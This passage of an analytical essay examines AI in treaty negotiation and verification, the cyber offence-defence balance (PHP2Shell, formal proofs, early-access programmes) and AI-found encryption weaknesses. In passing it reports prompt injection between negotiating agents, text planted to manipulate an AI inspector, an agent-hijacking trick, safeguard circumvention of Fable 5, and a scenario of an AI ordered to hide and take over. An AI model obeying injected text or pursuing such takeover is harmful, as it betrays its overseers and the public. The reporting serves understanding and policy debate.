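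AI could instead negotiate for each side. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents that people had designed. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less for themselves from each one. Prompt injection, slipping text into a conversation to trick the other AI into obeying it, also worked. GPT-4o-mini is small and old by now, but a government would want strong evidence that its own AI could resist such tricks before letting it negotiate about weapons.

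A subtler problem is that a country with weaker AI might accept a bad treaty without noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, agreeing 186 trades without consulting anyone. In parallel trials, some people got a weaker model. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. On average, people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A country that suspected it was at such a disadvantage might refuse to let AI negotiate at all, so rivals may first have to agree to use equally capable models.

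### Inspecting without giving away secrets

A treaty on AI would have to limit what computers do, and companies and armies have good reasons to hide what theirs are doing. An AI inspector might be able to check compliance without revealing their secrets. Both sides would examine the same model and agree on a narrow question, such as whether a data centre had trained anything above a certain size. They would install the model on a sealed computer at the site, where it would read the records and answer only yes or no. They would then wipe the computer to erase what the inspector had read, which they could not do with a human inspector's memory.

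The host could still give the AI false records, tamper with the computer, or plant text in the records to manipulate the AI. The AI also can't inspect a data centre that nobody has declared. Most proposals therefore start by tracking the chips used to train AI, perhaps by having the chips report their own location. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Nobody has yet used an AI inspector to enforce a treaty between rival states. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack describes workable ways to verify some agreements on AI, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could delay superintelligence for decades, but acknowledges that verification might leak sensitive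 information and that the United States would lose its lead.

### Making promises stick

Even perfect inspection can't make a country want to stay in an agreement. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left in 2018 anyway.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states fight mainly because they hide or exaggerate their strength and because they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligence. In the game, progress in AI can undermine a treaty. Suppose *p* × *s* is 2, which is enough to sustain the treaty when a lone racer gets 4. If better AI raises that prize to 7, *p* × *s* has to exceed 4,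 so the treaty fails. A country that expects to be ahead by then can't prove today that it will keep the treaty.

*Freeing Thucydides* proposes AI as the enforcer that agreements between rivals lack. Rivals could give control of their weapons to AI that followed agreed rules indefinitely, whereas a human government can always change its mind. The essay compares this to the American states handing control of armed force to a federal government. It predicts that leaders would trust such AIs because similar ones would already be running their armies. A commenter objected that, as the stakes rose, leaders might find the uncertainty intolerable and attack before they reached a deal. Nobody has tried anything close to the proposal, so its feasibility rests on guesses about AI that doesn't exist yet.

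Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a cruder form of deterrence that needs no treaty, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Carlsmith thinks this looks dangerously unstable, partly because it works only if countries can't defend their projects against sabotage.

### How the same tools could do harm

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt saw binding threats as one of the dangers of coordination tools. Such threats could start a new race. Suppose two countries are dividing territory worth 10, and a war would leave both with nothing. If one irreversibly programs its weapons to attack unless it gets 8, the other does better by accepting 2. Each therefore wants to commit first. If both demand 8 at once, their weapons will start a war that neither country wanted. A country could protect itself by committing never to give in to threats, but only if its rivals learned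 of this commitment before making any.

The same tools could make a coup easier to plan. Plotters have to worry that one of them will inform on the others, and a tool that let them verify one another's loyalty would remove that worry. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AIs are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take what belongs to everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety could also use the agreement to keep out new competitors.

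Agreements could also bind people too early. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small deals would quickly grow into comprehensive ones, because the parties would rather settle the balance of power forever than leave it open to challenge. The terms would then reflect who was strongest at the time, and might be fixed before people had thought about what they should value. Expiry dates would reduce this danger but weaken the agreement, since each side would have a reason to prepare for a race as the date approached.

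### Promises to pause

AI companies have made some promises to slow down, mostly without any agreement between them. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One would expect this in the game, where a player who slows alone gets the worst outcome.

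On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the change in February. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want faster AI progress. The criticism has some force even if a lone pause would have achieved little directly, because in a stag hunt a visible willingness to slow makes rivals more confident that they can slow too. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns that assuming rivals will defect can be self-fulfilling.

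Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

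Such language is encouraging, but by itself it is weak evidence of a country's intentions, because in both versions of the game a country that plans to race still gains if it can persuade its rival to slow down. The essay is somewhat better evidence than a speech to foreign diplomats, because *Qiushi* mainly addresses the Party's own officials. An offer to open Chinese data centres to inspectors would be much stronger evidence, because a country that planned to cheat would have more to lose from inspections.

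### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an offer is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also called Plan A. It uses a story to recommend that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that the plan faces a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, replied that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good.

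According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan, the two countries would start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. AIs at that level would spend years working on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, once people were very confident that the AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs control of nuclear weapons so that no leader could use the weapons for a coup or a war.

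In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo summarised the plan as four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread access to AI widely and keep the changes reversible. The last principle addresses the problem of growing temptation. If the deal collapsed after years of building computers, the race would resume faster than before, so the countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing. The initial verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

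In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that such a deal could work without trust. Each side would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and trust that its rival wouldn't use inspections to spy. He also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet.

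Another dispute is about whether a country would gain by cheating. AI Futures Project gives a secret programme less than a 10 percent chance of winning, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A commenter replied that China would gain from slowing America down whether or not its own secret programme succeeded. The payoffs in the game suggest that a low chance of winning isn't enough to deter cheating. If a cheater has a 10 percent chance of getting 4 and otherwise still gets 3, its expected payoff is 3.1, more than it would get by complying. But if getting caught ends the deal and leaves both countries racing for 2 each, a chance of getting caught above 10 percent makes cheating worse than complying. So the inspectors don't have to be very good, as long as both governments really would abandon the deal after catching a cheater.

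In the AI Futures Project discussion of the plan, a critic argued that limits on data centres might fail because open research could lead to algorithms that need far less computing power, so he wanted to restrict what researchers could publish. A co-author of the plan replied that this might have benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms, and it includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which the co-author thought might be even better.

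Plan A's authors put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. AI would help most in the later years, when the authors hope trusted AI forecasters would build political support for difficult policies. The governments would have to reach their first agreement without much of this help. The blog Bayesian Investor also predicts that AI will be weak at enforcing the deal when enforcement is most needed.

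## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

An agreement between governments to slow down AI development would not stop criminals, terrorists or any country that refused to sign. People would still have to defend themselves against anyone using AI to do harm. Both sides would have AI, so the hope that it would help with this problem depends on defenders gaining at least as much from it as attackers do.

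### How the balance shifts

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending, at a given level of technology. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance favours the defender. The balance differs between kinds of attack, so the same technology can make a border easier to defend while making a computer network harder to defend.

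Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance can also change simply because both sides invest more. Suppose a country can afford to wall off only half its border. Invaders can go around the wall, so it achieves little. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and invaders can no longer go around it.

Security flaws in software may work in a similar way. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, both at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, which on average number

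*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws helps attackers at first, and helps defenders once they can find most of the flaws. Having more resources also helps defenders. For example, if defenders find 90 of 100 flaws and attackers independently find 10, attackers will have, on average, only one they can use.

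Garfinkel and Dafoe add that two automated tools may be more likely than two people to find the same flaws, which would also favour defenders. But their simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them, and AI lets programmers write far more code.

### When both sides have the same AI

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In practice, defenders still have to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Publishing the patch can also help attackers by showing them the flaw.

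If organisations take 30 days to install a patch and attackers take 20 days to write an attack based on it, systems are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day but installation still takes 30, exposure rises to 29 days, even though both sides have the same AI.

Attackers gain in the first case because AI speeds up writing an attack much more than installing a patch. Writing an attack is mostly programming, while installing a patch may mean testing it on old equipment or waiting until a hospital can turn a system off. If AI made both tasks 20 times faster, installation would take a day and a half, writing an attack would take a day, and systems would be exposed for only half a day. When an attack takes a day to write, organisations have to install patches within 11 days to get back to 10 days of exposure.

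### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let outsiders run their own commands on a server.

A person had noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody knew then how an attacker could use it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls this delay a "structural failure".

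The flaw became urgent on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit it. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) credits AI with helping Calif's researchers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault on the same day. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this kind of overlap would favour defenders, but attackers with similar tools could have found the flaw too, and the patches were not due for another ten weeks.

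Some attackers apparently knew about the flaws early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to 17 October, four days before the patches. A server whose owner took 30 days to install them would therefore have been exposed for 34 days. Word of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the developers released the patches the next day. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and millions by the next day. One research team built a working attack in less than a day.

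Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected attackers to move much faster, but found the flaws harder to exploit than it had thought. The largest web hosts had also received the fixes before the public did. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reported on 29 October that one security firm had counted at least six successful attacks. Another firm alleged that a suspected Chinese group had broken into servers linked to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the number of servers at 25 and describes the attack as AI-assisted. These numbers are small for software that so many websites use, although careful spies may have broken into other servers unnoticed.

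Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The precautions were disruptive, since Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. There were few break-ins, but quick patching may be the reason, so the low number doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary.

AI did much more to find the flaws than to get them fixed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. PHP's security depends on a small group of volunteers and contractors (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). Between July and mid-October they published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps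 them sort the reports, but a person works on every patch. In November they had to fix seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

PHP's defenders had some of the best AI available, but governments that attack other countries may have good AI too. US officials believe intruders used an AI-powered system in recent breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Bosch 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*).

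### Proving that software is safe

Defenders who look for flaws one at a time never know how many are left. Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a program has a particular property, and a computer can check every step of the proof. Verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source code libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, describes work that would once have taken years of expert labour.

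Using AI to write machine-checked proofs clearly favours defenders. A proof can rule out every flaw of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. Users don't have to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it, because the checker would reject a faulty step. This avoids much of the problem of judging an AI's work, though somebody still has to make sure that the AI proved the right thing.

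A proof covers only the property it states. For one library, built for RISC-V computer chips, Claude proved that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several sequences of instructions at once. A program that never makes a memory error can still let in an attacker with a stolen password.

The PHP flaws involved memory errors, so proofs might one day prevent similar flaws. But PHP is a large program that runs extensions by many other developers, and a proof would have to cover what happens when a server runs out of memory at the wrong moment. Website owners would then have to install the verified version.

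### Why biology is different

An attacker who wants to cause a pandemic needs laboratory skills as well as information. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could make up for a lack of experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

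The result is less reassuring than it looks. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Pooling the results for individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, and did not test whether AI helps trained biologists.

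Later assessments are more worrying. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Finding out how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with today's models would take another trial like Hong's.

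Laboratory work slows attackers down, but many defences against a pandemic are slow too. Detection can't start until people are ill or shedding the virus. Someone then has to collect samples and test them in a laboratory. If infections double every three days, a 30-day delay means about a thousand times as many cases. AI could recognise an unusual pattern sooner, but only if someone has collected the samples.

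Designing a vaccine is already fast. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the United States didn't authorise it until December. Volunteers needed weeks to respond to the doses, and researchers had to wait until enough people in the trial had caught the disease to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and at the end of 2021 only about half the world's population was fully vaccinated. AI might improve trials and factories, but designing the vaccine faster would have saved at most about two days.

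Masks, protective suits and air filters also need materials, factories and transport. Unlike most vaccines, though, they can work against a disease nobody has identified yet, so countries can have them ready before an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so it isn't clear that more investment on both sides would eventually favour defenders, as it does in their software model. It might not, because defenders have to manufacture every mask to protect against a virus that copies itself.

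### When many people have powerful AI

Even a good defence may eventually fail if enough people can attack. Herd hopes to use intent alignment as a stepping stone to value alignment, but fears that a disaster could happen first. He expects the first AIs with general human-level ability to follow orders, partly because the people in charge of AI projects like power. Whoever builds the first one probably won't stop others from building more, because that would take sabotage, close monitoring and more nerve than most people have, and might start a nuclear war. AI that can improve itself would then spread. Sooner or later, someone would order their AI to hide, make itself more capable and take over, and the first person to do so would probably win.

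The risk of disaster depends heavily on how many people have such AI. If each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others, then with nine people, the current number of nuclear-armed states, the chance of at least one disaster within 50 years would be about 36 percent. With 1,000 people, it would be about 63 percent in the first year.

One reply is that defenders may keep a large lead in resources. An alliance that developed such AI first could have far more computing power than any newcomer and would keep improving its systems, so a lone attacker would start behind and fall further behind. Suppose this made each of the 1,000 people a hundred times less likely to succeed. The chance of a disaster would fall to 1 percent in the first year, but would still reach 39 percent over 50 years. Defenders would therefore have to keep reducing the risk. If they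 could halve it every year, the total chance of a disaster would never exceed about 2 percent, no matter how many years passed.

Critics also see a contradiction in Herd's argument. If one attack could win permanently, the first group with powerful AI could have used the same ability to stop powerful AI from spreading. If that group couldn't win this way, a latecomer shouldn't be able to either. Herd answers that such an act might be possible but bloody, so responsible leaders would put it off and the worst leader might be the one to attempt it. The contradiction also disappears if the attacker only wants to destroy, since a terrorist can cause a catastrophe without gaining control.

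Others expect people to adapt. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears that the balance will be massively upset with predictions that oil shortages would bring down civilisation. High oil prices gave people a reason to find more oil and use less of it, just as cheaper attacks would give them a reason to spend more on defence. Some optimists add that death rates in war show no clear long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, are very hard to defend against but have killed nobody in war since 1945. Adaptation also takes time, which people may not have if the first successful attack is catastrophic.

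Herd thinks people could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of such AIs. He hopes that leaders who see how dangerous this is will agree to stop the spread of these AIs.

### Which domains favour defenders

In software, AI will probably favour defenders in the long run, at least for widely used programs with enough money and staff. Their maintainers can distribute a fix or a verified library to every user at almost no cost. Until then, attackers may well gain more from AI, especially against old devices that nobody updates. More money for maintainers and faster installation of fixes would shorten this period, and both are possible with current technology.

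In biology, attackers seem likely to gain more from AI than defenders unless countries build up physical defences first. There is much less evidence than in software, because attacks are rare and the best trial used models that are now out of date. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one defence that can keep pace with AI, since much of it is software, but it works only if suppliers use it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence, unlike the border wall, to get harder as both sides add missiles. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits and 100 produce 25, even though the defender fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. Drones might be different, because defenders could fill the air around a target with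 their own, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

Better defence in one domain won't protect people from attacks in another. Someone who can no longer break into a power station's computers may still be able to release a pathogen, so Herd's argument requires only that attackers stay ahead in one domain.

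## What happens when defenders and governments get frontier AI first?

A developer can let chosen defenders or public bodies use a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, before its general release. The hope is that they will fix the weaknesses it finds before attackers have anything as good. During 2026 the leading American developers tried this on a large scale, mainly in software security.

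### What a head start is worth

A head start protects nobody until defenders have found a flaw, written a fix and got users to install it. Suppose the chosen defenders look after a share *c* of the systems that need protecting, and take *d* days to find the flaws and write the fixes. After that, half of the remaining users install the fixes every *h* days. If attackers get equally good AI after *H* days, the share of systems that are safe by then is

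*c* × (1 − ½ⁿ), where *n* = (*H* − *d*) / *h*.

In the first row of the table, defenders look after half of all systems and have a 60-day head start. They take 45 days to prepare fixes, and every 30 days half of the remaining users install them. Each later row changes one of these invented numbers.

| Case | Systems safe when attackers catch up |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 15% |
| Head start twice as long | 41% |
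| Defenders of all systems get access | 29% |
| Fixes ready in half the time | 29% |
| Users install fixes twice as fast | 25% |

Doubling the head start helps most here because defenders spend the first 45 days preparing and can use all of the extra time to install fixes. But a developer controls only its own release date and can't stop a rival from releasing a similar model. It has more control over which defenders get early access. A head start of any length does nothing for systems whose defenders have neither the model nor the fixes.

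### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the best-known early-access programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of technology and security firms first because it was concerned that the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

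Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project's roughly 200 partners are a tiny share of that number, but they can protect a great many people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people.

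By one measure, the head start lasted 63 days, less than the 90 days software companies usually give maintainers to fix a flaw before publishing it. This counts from the launch of Glasswing to 9 June, when, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against hacking. But if the safeguards work, attackers don't get the same help from Fable 5, and the head start lasts until someone releases a similar model without them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, so from about December 2026.

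### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
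|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week between these dates, while Anthropic reported about 149. At the rate they were fixing flaws, the rest would take them almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or concern flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss some fixes. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

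By November, Claude models had found 37,966 suspected flaws and outside security firms had checked only about one in six, so finding flaws was no longer the slowest step. Companies that scanned their own code moved much faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to being able to change the code themselves. Paying people to check reports and write fixes might therefore protect open-source software more than giving another company a better model.

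Outsiders have questioned the numbers. The security firms judged 94 percent of the flaws they checked to be real, but real flaws are not always dangerous. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could check his figures against the ledger.

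The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project a fantastic PR move and objecting that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to judge it. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. There is better evidence that it is unusually good at attacks, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

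None of these figures measures how much safer people are. The dashboard counts a flaw as fixed when maintainers release a patch, whether or not users install it. It also can't show how many of the flaws attackers would have found. Researchers could get a better estimate of the safety gain by comparing later break-ins through software Claude scanned with those through similar software it didn't scan.

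### Letting more defenders in

OpenAI began with a broader approach. In April 2026, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Applicants verify their identity, and those who provide more evidence of their work can ask for models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It credited its Codex Security tool with helping to fix more than 3,000 serious flaws, but did not estimate how many of those flaws developers would have fixed without it.

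OpenAI became more selective as its models improved. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced only a limited preview of the newest security model. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went to a small number of approved customers in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model turned 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for an earlier model, and found 81 serious new flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla began to fix soon afterwards.

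A public contest is another way to help defenders. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, seven systems together found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. DARPA had the finalists publish their systems as open-source software, which made them available to small defenders as soon as large ones, and also to attackers. Because the contest rewarded patches as well as discoveries, it encouraged work on patching, where Glasswing later got stuck. But patches are easier to judge for planted flaws than for flaws in ordinary software, because the answer is already known.

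### Government testers

Government institutes mostly use early access to test models and their safeguards. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Soon after the release, CAISI's testers found two flaws that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It controlled the product and could update it for everyone, which is an advantage over open-source software.

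In the weeks before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, the UK institute and private firms also tried to break its safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). No tester found a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The US government still restricted the model three days after the launch.

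The order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version for Glasswing partners, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off everyone, including American defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models already on sale could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though CAISI also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

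Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, but foreign partners were still waiting four days later. The interruption probably did limited damage, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview. But partners learned that they could lose a new tool within hours. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked for fixed rules to replace such case-by-case decisions. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for vetting powerful models.

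### Weaknesses in encryption

In late 2026 AI found weaknesses that no maintainer could patch. Encryption keeps messages secret by forcing anyone without the key to solve a mathematical problem that would take far too long. If the problem is easier than people thought, everyone who relies on it has to switch to a method based on different mathematics. Governments and companies were already planning to switch to "post-quantum" methods, which should withstand future quantum computers.

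News of two separate discoveries came out within days of each other, and many people confused them. The first, which Anthropic published on 30 November, was a theoretical attack on mathematics related to the new post-quantum methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, explains that the attack was not serious enough for anyone to abandon those methods. The second concerns encryption that people use today. OpenAI and Anthropic each found it while testing unreleased models, and neither has published it.

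Both companies told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum methods faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that these systems already faced a deadline on 1 January. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

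The NSA also seems to have wanted less research. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this at the time. Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency was also considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users could do, and getting the first look at important findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

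On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately and describing them as no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They would move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

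Goldwasser's argument is plausible, since two companies made the discovery independently within months. But a pause could still help if it delayed a leak or a third discovery by even half a year, because banks and hospitals could use the time to switch. A pause could also backfire, because defenders would learn about the next weakness later, perhaps from an attack.

Secrecy has a similar drawback. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the private owners of knowledge about where encryption fails. A hospital that can't replace everything at once needs to know what to replace first, but neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the advice people got instead. Matthew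 Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key encryption. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's wording, as attackers also can, that common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people thought, but that RSA might be adequate for a while.

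The head start came too late to protect some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to decrypt them later. If a foreign agency copied a diplomat's messages last year, changing the encryption now won't protect them.

### Governments as users

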